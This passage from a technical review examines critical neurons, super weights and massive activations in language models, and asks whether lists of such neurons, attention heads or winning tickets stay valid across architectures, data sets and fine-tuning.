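| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
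| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Testing these neurons one at a time would have made all of them look unimportant.

The four neurons in the table appear to be redundant, because any one of them is enough to prevent the collapse. Qin and colleagues suggest instead that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but such a circuit would fail when any part was missing. The toy (0.5, 0.5) network was also redundant, since either unit could keep the decision at "yes".

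They also conclude that their method finds the minimal set. The test shows that no smaller group among these four neurons breaks the two models, but it can't rule out a smaller group elsewhere, because the search never tried neurons further down the ranking.

### Independence from the input

The claim that the architecture fixes these neurons rests largely on evidence that they stay the same whatever text the model reads. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, very short texts gave between 10 and 39 critical neurons, but texts of ten or more tokens always gave seven. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further, 16 texts in five languages all gave three critical neurons, reportedly the same three.

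This shows that the set doesn't depend on the input. The set could still depend on training, because a trained model has the same weights whatever text it reads. In the toy (1, 0) network, only unit 1 can be critical, no matter the input, but the (0, 1) network has the same architecture and depends on unit 2.

Qin and colleagues also removed the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from two earlier Llama models of the same size, and both broke down. But a model made by further training an older one inherits most of the older model's weights. If the original training made these neurons critical, they would probably still be critical in the descendants.

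Permutation symmetry also prevents the architecture from determining which neurons are critical. In a transformer, we can reorder the elements of the residual stream without changing the output, as long as we reorder all the weights that read from or write to them to match. The architecture could still determine how many neurons are critical and where in the network they are.

### Six pairs with the same architecture

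The study's results allow a rough test of whether architecture fixes the number. Several of its models come in pairs that share a design and size. One model in each pair is tuned to follow instructions, and the other is a "distilled" model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing model on reasoning examples from its much larger R1 model. Qin and colleagues don't compare the pairs this way.

| Design | Critical neurons, instruction-tuned | Critical neurons, distilled | Perplexity before removal, instruction-tuned | Perplexity before removal, distilled |
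|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5 | 3 | 10.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama 70B | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11 | 23 | 12.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 3 | 9.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 | 4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 28 | 7.4 | 9.4 |

The published figures imply that the two models in each pair have the same total number of neurons to within about 1%, which is consistent with a shared architecture. The number of critical neurons differs in five of the six pairs, so the architecture doesn't seem to fix it. The distilled model has fewer critical neurons in four pairs and more in one.

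The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the number of critical neurons is the rank of the last neuron that must be removed to make the model collapse. Suppose two models each collapse when neurons A and B are both removed. If A and B rank first and second in one model, its count is two. If they rank first and fifth in the other, its count is five, although both models depend on the same pair. A distilled model could therefore have a different count only because further training changed how strongly some unimportant neurons react to noise.

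The tenfold limit is also harder to interpret when the models start from different perplexities. The distilled Qwen2.5 1.5B has to pass a perplexity of 600, while its partner has to pass only about 120. This might explain why breaking the distilled model takes more neurons in that pair, but it can't explain the pairs in which it takes fewer.

The paper doesn't state which release each distilled model started from, so the members of a pair may also differ in their earlier training. It also doesn't compare their critical neurons, so the three in the distilled 70B model could all be among the seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Removing each model's critical neurons from its partner, as Qin and colleagues did for the older Llama models, would show whether the same neurons are critical in both.

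The number of layers doesn't predict the number of critical neurons either. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the two with 28 layers have 11 and 10, the one with 48 layers has 4, and the one with 64 layers has 45. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, has only 3.

### Super weights

Removing a single connection is sometimes enough to break a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a few "super weights", at most six per model, whose removal ruins the model's output. The table shows the effect of removing the only one in Llama 7B.

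| Change to Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2 | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

Each super weight is in a down projection, where it connects one feed-forward neuron to one element of the residual stream. If x<sub>k</sub> is the activation of feed-forward neuron k, the down projection adds

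m<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> W<sub>jk</sub> x<sub>k</sub>

to element j of the stream. Suppose that a typical activation is 0.5 and a typical weight 0.02, so that each term of the sum is about 0.01. If one neuron has an activation of 200 and its weight is 2, that term alone is 400 and outweighs thousands of others. Yu and colleagues call the result a super activation. Skip connections carry it through the later layers at almost the same size. In Llama 7B, removing the super weight reduced the super activation by 75%.

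Removing neuron k or output m<sub>j</sub> in that layer also removes this product, so a super weight could make two units critical, a feed-forward neuron and an element of the layer's output. This may be why Qin and colleagues found so many critical neurons in the down projection.

Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the super weight raised the probability of a comma about tenfold.

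Yu and colleagues give a table of super weight positions in several public models, which is better evidence about architecture than the distilled pairs. Meta trained Llama and Llama 2 separately, but at the 7B and 13B sizes their designs are essentially the same apart from the length of text they can process. The table numbers the layers from 0.

| Model | Super weights | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 | 2 |
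| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 |

The layer changed at both sizes, and the number changed at one. Permutation symmetry can't explain these differences, so they must come from training. The two generations differ in both training data and seed, though, and we can't separate their effects using the list. The layer is the more reliable comparison because the number depends on when the search stops, and Yu and colleagues stopped once the largest activations had become much smaller.

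All the super weights on the list are in down projections, and most are in the first few layers. The paper states that they are always in an early layer, but its list includes one in layer 10 of Llama 30B and one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. A model's super weights also tend to write to the same few elements of the stream. OLMo-7B has four, in four different layers, and all write to element 269.

### Do all language models have super weights?

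Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models with known super weights, and all five broke down. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect, and they concluded that super weights aren't universal.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight isn't the largest weight in its model, and that removing thousands of larger ones does little harm. The five other models may have super weights that a search by size can't find. Searching those models for sudden spikes in activation, as Yu and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

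Subramanian and colleagues also ran 1,000 Wikipedia texts through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so for every text, while the next most consistent weight did so for only 63% of them. Qin and colleagues reported the same kind of independence from the input, but Subramanian and colleagues interpret it more cautiously, as a property of the pretrained model rather than its architecture.

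In another experiment, they trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections instead raised accuracy to 64%. The largest weights seem to work only with the values that the rest of the network learned alongside them, which is hard to explain if the architecture alone determines their role.

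### How one large activation can matter so much

According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), a super activation is an example of what other researchers call a massive activation, a value a thousand to ten thousand times the typical size for its layer. Massive activations usually appear at only a few tokens, often the first in a text.

Such a value affects every other element at that token when the model normalises the stream, which in many models means dividing each element by the root mean square of all the elements. Suppose the stream has 4,096 elements, all of size 1. The root mean square is 1, so the division changes nothing. If one element grows to 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 15.7, and the others shrink to about 0.064 before they reach the next layer. Removing the large element leaves the others at about 1, roughly 16 times as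 large, and the later layers never received such values at this token during training.

Another experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this explanation. They multiplied the critical neurons' activations by various factors instead of setting them to zero. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distilled Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
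| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Multiplying the activations by −1 changes each one twice as much as multiplying them by 0, but causes far less damage. The model therefore seems to depend more on the size of these activations than on their sign. Reversing the sign of an element doesn't change the root mean square, so the rest of the stream keeps its usual size. The scaling factor also has a threshold between 0.5 and 0.3, which could explain why the collapse is sudden. If several neurons together keep the stream large, a model could lose all but one of them before the total became too small.

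The ranking method also favours neurons with large activations. If noise changes every activation by 10%, an activation of 1,000 shifts by 100, while an activation of 1 shifts by 0.1.

Qin and colleagues believe they have ruled out unusually large activations as the explanation, but two of their arguments are weak. They obtained nearly the same results at higher numerical precision. That excludes rounding errors, but an activation can be huge without causing any. They also report that, in three models, removing the neurons changed the normalisation by an average of exactly zero across all layers. This can't describe the size of the stream, which must change when large values disappear from it. They may have compared the stored weights of the normalisation layers, which removing a neuron doesn't affect.

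The comparison with other rankings is a better argument. Removing up to 1,000 neurons with the largest activations did much less damage than removing the few critical ones. So the critical neurons can't simply be those with the largest activations, even if large activations are part of the reason they matter.

Size doesn't fully explain why super weights matter either. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama 7B but restored the super activation, they recovered only about two fifths of the lost accuracy. The super weight also affects the same element of the residual stream at every other token, and those smaller effects may account for the rest.

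### Two models that describe pictures

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for critical neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that answer questions about pictures. Each combines an image-processing part with a version of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the feed-forward layers have the same sizes in both, so they seem like a good test of whether two models with the same language architecture have the same critical neurons.

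Lu and colleagues asked the models to describe pictures of ten kinds of object, including dogs, trains and cups. They ranked the neurons and removed more and more of them. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and its descriptions no longer matched the pictures.

| Neurons removed before collapse | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Gate projection | 5 | 1,200–10,600 |
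| Down projection | 4 | 1,000–14,400 |

In LLaVA-1.5, removing the same four or five neurons broke the model for all ten kinds of object. In InstructBLIP, the number of neurons that had to be removed depended on the object, and was by far the highest for trains. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect on either model.

The image-processing parts had no such small group of neurons that could break the model's language. Removing enough neurons there made the descriptions wrong, but perplexity rose at most about fivefold. In LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, even that much damage required removing 17 to 30% of the neurons.

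Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA-1.5. But they ranked neurons by activation size in LLaVA-1.5 and by activation times gradient in InstructBLIP. The second score can badly underestimate the effect of removing a massive activation. In the example with 4,096 elements, it predicts that removing the large element would double the size of the others, when removal would actually make them 16 times as large. InstructBLIP may therefore have a few critical neurons that rank so low that the search removed a thousand others first. The search also removed neurons 100 at a time, so it couldn't have isolated a group of four.

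The study doesn't report whether the two models share any critical neurons, and it notes that the groups it found may include more neurons than are needed to break the models. The difference between 4 and 1,000 is therefore poor evidence that training changed the number of critical neurons. Ranking the neurons in both models individually by activation size would make the comparison much more informative.

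In LLaVA-1.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 31, two of the four neurons in the down projection are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30. Yu and colleagues also found the super weight of Llama 2 7B in layer 1. If LLaVA's Vicuna descends from that model, the neurons in layer 1 may be the ones that receive its super activation.

The neurons in layer 30 may cancel massive activations rather than create them. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang et al. (2025) found that the very large vectors at certain tokens shrink suddenly in a particular layer. A neuron that cancels a massive activation just before the output could be as necessary as one that creates it, because otherwise the large value would dominate the final normalisation. This would explain why critical neurons tend to be near both ends of a model, but no one has yet tested it on the neurons that Lu and colleagues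 identified.

### What creates massive activations?

A network's architecture affects how far a massive activation spreads. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed the residual connections from networks. Massive activations still formed in the early layers but largely no longer reached the later ones, so a single early neuron couldn't influence every later layer in the same way.

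The architecture also seems to affect where they form. In GPT, Pythia-160M and vision transformers, they appeared in the early layers, while in ResNet-18 they grew gradually from layer to layer. They formed in networks trained on Shakespeare, photographs and handwritten digits, so they don't require any particular kind of data.

Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes massive activations to gated feed-forward layers, which multiply one projection by another. Gating may make these activations larger, since multiplying two fairly large numbers gives a very large one. But it can't be necessary, because Pythia has massive activations and its feed-forward layers have no gate.

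Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, studied six models from four families and traced massive activations in each to a single element of the input to a feed-forward layer. The element's position is fixed within a model, but the rule for triggering a massive activation varies between models. In some, the layer produces one when the element is large enough, and in others when it is small enough. Because the models also differ in architecture, the comparison can't show whether training alone would change the rule.

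The trained weights can also explain the independence from the input. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compared the vectors at tokens with massive activations across several tasks. Once a massive activation had formed, the vector pointed in almost the same direction whatever the text. The model adds no special start marker to its input, so the shared direction can't come from every text beginning with the same token. Wang et al. could explain these vectors from the layers' weight matrices, and suggest using them as a signature to identify a language model, which would only work if the vectors differ between trained models.

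The outliers develop during training. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unusually large weights emerged gradually, starting early in pre-training. Most of the team works at Apple, whose summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, lists how a few weights come to have so much influence as an open question.

The optimiser is a plausible influence. Adam's step sizes differ between weights, which may make it easier for training to build up a huge value in one element of the residual stream than to spread the same vector length over thousands. Plain SGD wouldn't favour single elements in this way. But the architecture could also contribute, because many normalisation layers learn a separate scale for each element. Training the same network with both optimisers, with and without these scales, would separate the two influences.

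The effect of the seed would be easier to measure. Pythia-160M has massive activations, and the additional Pythia runs described earlier repeat its training with other seeds. If the massive activations formed in the same layer and in the same number of elements in all ten runs, that would be good evidence that the architecture and the shared training settings determine both. If the layer varied between runs, as it did between Llama and Llama 2, that would show that the location of such influential neurons can depend on chance.

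## Does a list of critical neurons carry over to new data or a fine-tuned model?

Finding a model's critical neurons takes a lot of computation, so a list that stayed valid after further training would be useful. Whether the list stays valid depends first on which weights the new training starts from.

A list of neuron numbers doesn't carry over to a model retrained from new random weights, because the numbers no longer refer to the same neurons. Fine-tuning instead continues the training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set. Each neuron keeps its number and starts from its existing weights, so researchers can directly compare the lists from before and after fine-tuning, although a neuron on both lists may have changed its role.

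### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the score with which Xie and colleagues compared the critical neurons of different pictures. For two lists A and B, it is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the list is 3, 17, 42 and 88 before fine-tuning and 17, 42, 60 and 91 afterwards, two of the six distinct neurons are on both lists, so J is 0.33.

Whether a Jaccard index (J) of 0.33 is high depends on the length of the lists. Two lists of a and b neurons, drawn at random from N neurons, share ab/N neurons on average. With 1,000 neurons, J is about 0.05 for two random lists of 100 and 0.33 for two random lists of 500.

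*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) searches 9,216 neurons of the language model BERT for those that help recognise AI-written text, and makes a separate list for each AI system that wrote the texts. The lists for GPT-2 and another model, MPT, share 12 neurons and have a J of 0.12, which implies about 56 neurons per list. Two random lists of that size would share a third of a neuron on average and have a J of 0.003. The measured J is therefore 40 times what chance predicts, yet 88% of the neurons on the two lists appear on only one of them. Reporting only one of these figures can make the lists look very similar or very different.

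J also has a practical upper limit, because rankings can vary with the data even when the model stays the same. Mishra's rankings of single neurons hardly agreed between two halves of the same data for the same model. If two halves of the data give a J of 0.4 for an unchanged model, a J of 0.38 after fine-tuning is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

Finally, J falls when a list gets shorter, even if no new neurons join it. If a list of 100 critical neurons shrinks to 20 of them, J is 0.2. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller list, which gives 1 here. The paper tracks the neurons behind a grammatical ability through training and finds that the lists tend to shrink, with each mostly contained in the one before. In a few models, though, the neurons on the list changed abruptly.

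### The same model on new data

In the BERT study the weights never changed, so the lists differ only because the texts differ. The average J over all pairs of AI systems was 0.073. Lists were more alike for similar systems. J ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 for pairs of instruction-tuned systems, but was at most 0.05 for pairs with only one instruction-tuned system, and three of those pairs had no neuron in common.

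Languages follow the same pattern. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the neurons specific to each of 12 languages and finds that related languages consistently share more of them than unrelated ones.

The effect of task similarity also depends on the layer. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) lists the 500 most active neurons for each of several subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects share many neurons. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects still share many, but dissimilar ones share far fewer. The overlap rises again in layer 35. A list from an early layer may therefore carry over to a new subject when a list from a middle layer does not. These lists are based on activity, though, and the neurons that matter most under ablation might be different.

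The most critical neurons on a list seem to carry over better than the rest. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) compares lists of what it calls value neurons from different data sets. The overlap is above chance throughout and rises sharply as the selection narrows to the most critical neurons. The arithmetic neurons described earlier showed the same tendency.

### Does fine-tuning reuse the old parts?

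The best-known evidence for reuse concerns attention heads, not single neurons. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on), and the model has to complete "Box F contains the". They found 72 heads that could do this alone. They then tested whether the same 72 heads could still do it in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with the activations of all other heads replaced by averages. The table gives the accuracy in percent. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

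| Model | Fine-tuned on | All heads | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, few added weights | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random groups of heads of the same size scored 0 or 1%, so the old list carries over. Prakash and colleagues also copied the activations of the listed heads from the fine-tuned models into the original model, which improved its accuracy. Later layers must therefore still use these heads' outputs in much the same way.

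But the old heads don't explain most of the improvement. Training on arithmetic added 16 points, and the 72 heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of those. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, which roughly include the original 72. If the 175 included all 72, J would be only 0.41, even though fine-tuning had discarded none of the original heads. The number of added heads is somewhat uncertain, because the search method has no clear cut-off for how many heads to include.

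The test also left every feed-forward layer intact. It can't tell us whether the neurons in those layers stayed the same.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well, so fine-tuning had little to add. They chose mathematical tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning. On sums with numbers up to 300, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to about 80%. At several points during fine-tuning, they selected the 5% of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that mattered most to the answer. The set of selected connections changed two to three times as much as the set of components they joined. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components rather than just adding new ones.

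Part of that gap comes from the counting rule, which includes a head in the selected network as long as at least one of its connections is included. A head can lose nine of its ten connections and still count as unchanged, so components will nearly always look more stable than connections. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since both find that most of the old components remain in use.

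The location of the changes is probably the more useful finding. The early layers changed very little. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and connections changed mostly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues tested whether location matters by fine-tuning the model again with extra trainable weights in the five layers that had changed most. Accuracy on the sums was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. However, identifying the layers that change most requires completing one round of fine-tuning first.

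### When training goes on for longer

Fine-tuning is usually short, but over long training, roles can move to other components even if the task and the kind of data stay the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of their original training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 learned to copy the right name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost this role, and a head in the last layer took on more of it.

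The model's accuracy barely fell. Tigges and colleagues broke the name task into three steps and measured how much each depended on the expected kind of head. These measurements stayed stable while individual heads changed roles. The model still solved the task the same way, but a list of heads made after 10 billion training tokens would have been partly wrong by 50 billion.

The lists were more stable in larger models, though even there some changed considerably late in training. The tasks were all simple enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

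### Neuron lists before and after fine-tuning

There is much less evidence about single neurons, and the lists seem to agree less. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared models before and after instruction tuning on two ordinary tasks, naming capital cities and matching verbs to their subjects. The two versions shared 12 to 29% of the 200 neurons most strongly associated with a task, though both sets were in the same layers.

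This overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in the study, has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists of 200 would share about 0.15% of their members. Even if both lists were drawn only from the last tenth of the layers, they would share only about 1.5%. Still, at least 70% of the neurons on the old list were missing from the new one.

Some of this turnover may be noise. Herring and colleagues used only 16 prompts to find the neurons for each of these tasks, and they selected neurons by activity rather than by the effect of removing them. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with 16 other prompts would show how much of the turnover comes from fine-tuning.

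The study mainly examines how models refuse harmful requests. Neurons that distinguish such requests exist in similar late layers before instruction tuning, but they control refusals only afterwards. Instruction tuning can therefore give part of a network a new function without changing its location.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* reports that the value neurons also overlapped more than expected by chance between models fine-tuned from the same original model.

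The results for heads and neurons aren't directly comparable. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old list still works in the new model, whereas Herring and colleagues tested whether a new search returns the same list. In a model with enough redundancy, an old list could still work even if a new search ranked other neurons higher.

### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely, though some versions use answers collected beforehand.

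*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

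They also tested whether different training runs change the same weights, and reported the overlap as a share of each run's changed weights. The table shows these shares converted to Jaccard similarities.

| Difference between the two runs | Weights changed (%) | J | J by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7 and 36.7 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Training data | 36.7 and 14.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9 and 23.0 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

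The overlap is about twice what chance would produce, both with a new seed and with new data. The raw overlap is much lower with new data, but one of the runs on different data changed far fewer weights, which also lowers the overlap expected by chance. The last row involves a different original model, so its higher ratio doesn't show that changing everything is less disruptive.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the original model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. Rounding could also explain some of the overlap between the weights that different runs change. The models store weights in bfloat16, which has few digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, and one near 0.002 in steps of about 0.000015. Small updates are therefore more likely to be lost when the weight is large, and two runs may change the same weights simply because those weights are small.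 Comparing the overlap with that of random weights of the same sizes would show how much of it rounding explains.

How far the new data is from the model's existing behaviour seems to matter more than whether the training is supervised or reinforcement learning. About 91% of one model's weights stayed the same after supervised training on good answers it had produced itself. Another model had preference training (counted here as reinforcement learning) on unfamiliar text, and only about 7% of its weights stayed the same.

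Changing a small share of the weights can still change nearly every neuron slightly. The changes were spread almost evenly over the layers. If a neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and 10% of all weights change, about 400 of its own will probably change.

*Thinking Sparks!* found that the attention heads that became important during supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly constant. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, heads gained and lost importance between checkpoints, and the final set was small and had little in common with the supervised one. The comparison covers heads rather than neurons, and much of it is correlational, but it's a good reason not to infer a list's stability from the number of changed weights.

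### Training a sparse network on another data set

A third option, between fine-tuning and starting over, is to keep part of the network's structure and train it almost from the beginning. Large networks contain small subnetworks that can learn nearly as well as the full network if they start from the weights they had early in the original training. Researchers call these subnetworks winning tickets, after the idea that their random starting weights were lucky.

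In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested whether a winning ticket found on one data set also works on another. They trained a network, removed the 20% of connections with the smallest weights, and returned the remaining weights to their values from early in training. They repeated this up to 30 times, removing 20% of the remaining connections each time, which left 11% after 10 rounds and 0.12% after 30. They then trained the sparse network on a new data set, with a new output layer, and compared it with a random sparse network that had the same number of connections.

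Morcos and colleagues tested VGG19 and ResNet-50 on six image data sets, ranging from clothing and house numbers to ImageNet and Places365, a large collection of scenes. They trained six networks with different seeds for each comparison. On ImageNet and Places365, the two largest data sets, they tested only tickets from large data sets, to save computation.

Tickets from ImageNet and Places365 did nearly as well on every data set as tickets found on that data set. VGG19 lost only a little accuracy on the large data sets with 0.1% of its weights left, while ResNet-50 began to fail with 5 to 10% left. Tickets from small data sets transferred less well. The number of classes also mattered, since CIFAR-100 tickets did better than CIFAR-10 tickets although both data sets have 50,000 training images.

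Tickets for VGG19 also carried over between the optimisers SGD and Adam, except that tickets found with SGD and trained with Adam did worse than random networks when few connections had been removed. These tickets still did much better than random networks when most connections had been removed.

This is strong evidence that the ticket carries over, but the ticket is a set of connections and their early weights, not a list of critical neurons. The method selects individual connections, so a neuron disappears only if it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing ones. Copying only the connections into a network with new random weights would lose part of the benefit.

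Those early weights were also partly trained. Morcos and colleagues took them after one pass through the smaller data sets and after three passes through ImageNet and Places365. An ImageNet ticket therefore started from weights trained on more than three million image presentations, while a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 ticket started from weights trained on 50,000. The extra training may be one reason tickets from large data sets transfer so well, but it can't explain the advantage of CIFAR-100 over CIFAR-10.

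A further test on CIFAR-10 separated the effect of how many connections each layer keeps from the effect of which ones it keeps. Random networks did much better when each layer had as many connections as in the winning ticket, even if the connections were shuffled within the layer. Keeping the exact connections helped somewhat more, and the ticket with its own weights did best. Much of what transfers may therefore be the number of connections in each layer. The random networks in the main experiment weren't matched to the ticket in this way, so their poor results exaggerate how much the particular connections matter.

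### Pruning, testing and explaining a model that will be trained again

The main risk of pruning a model before fine-tuning it is removing parts that the fine-tuned model would have used. The two arithmetic models used about a hundred heads for tracking objects that the original didn't need. Removing them after fine-tuning lowered performance by 9 or 10 points. Removing them beforehand might do less damage, because the remaining heads could adapt during training, but no one has tested this on these models. It is safer to fine-tune first and prune afterwards. If the model has to be pruned first, it is probably better to select the parts to keep using broad, varied data than a narrow task, as the tickets from large data sets suggest.

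If the network will be retrained from new random weights, the number of connections or neurons to keep in each layer is more reasonable to reuse than the indices of particular neurons. These counts are only a first guess, though, because the share of critical neurons differed greatly between the two VGG16 networks described earlier.

Testing has a similar problem. Suppose a company approves a model after checking its behaviour on inputs that activate all its known critical neurons. After fine-tuning, those inputs may still activate the same neurons but miss others that have since become critical. Passing the old tests is then little evidence that the newly critical neurons work properly, and those neurons most need testing.

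The company can run two experiments to check how much of its list is still good. In the first, it ablates the listed neurons in the new model and compares the damage with that from ablating random neurons in the same layers, matched for activity. If ablating the listed neurons does no more damage, the list is out of date. In the second, it keeps the listed neurons and ablates everything else in the layers under study, as Prakash and colleagues did with heads. If performance drops, the model now depends on neurons that aren't on the list. Only the second experiment reveals newly recruited neurons, so a company that ran only the first could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

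A neuron can stay critical while its role changes, so an explanation such as "this neuron detects snow" has to be checked separately. One way is to run the same varied set of pictures through both versions of the model and compare the neuron's activations. This takes little computation, and with a fine-tuned model nobody has to search for the neuron first.
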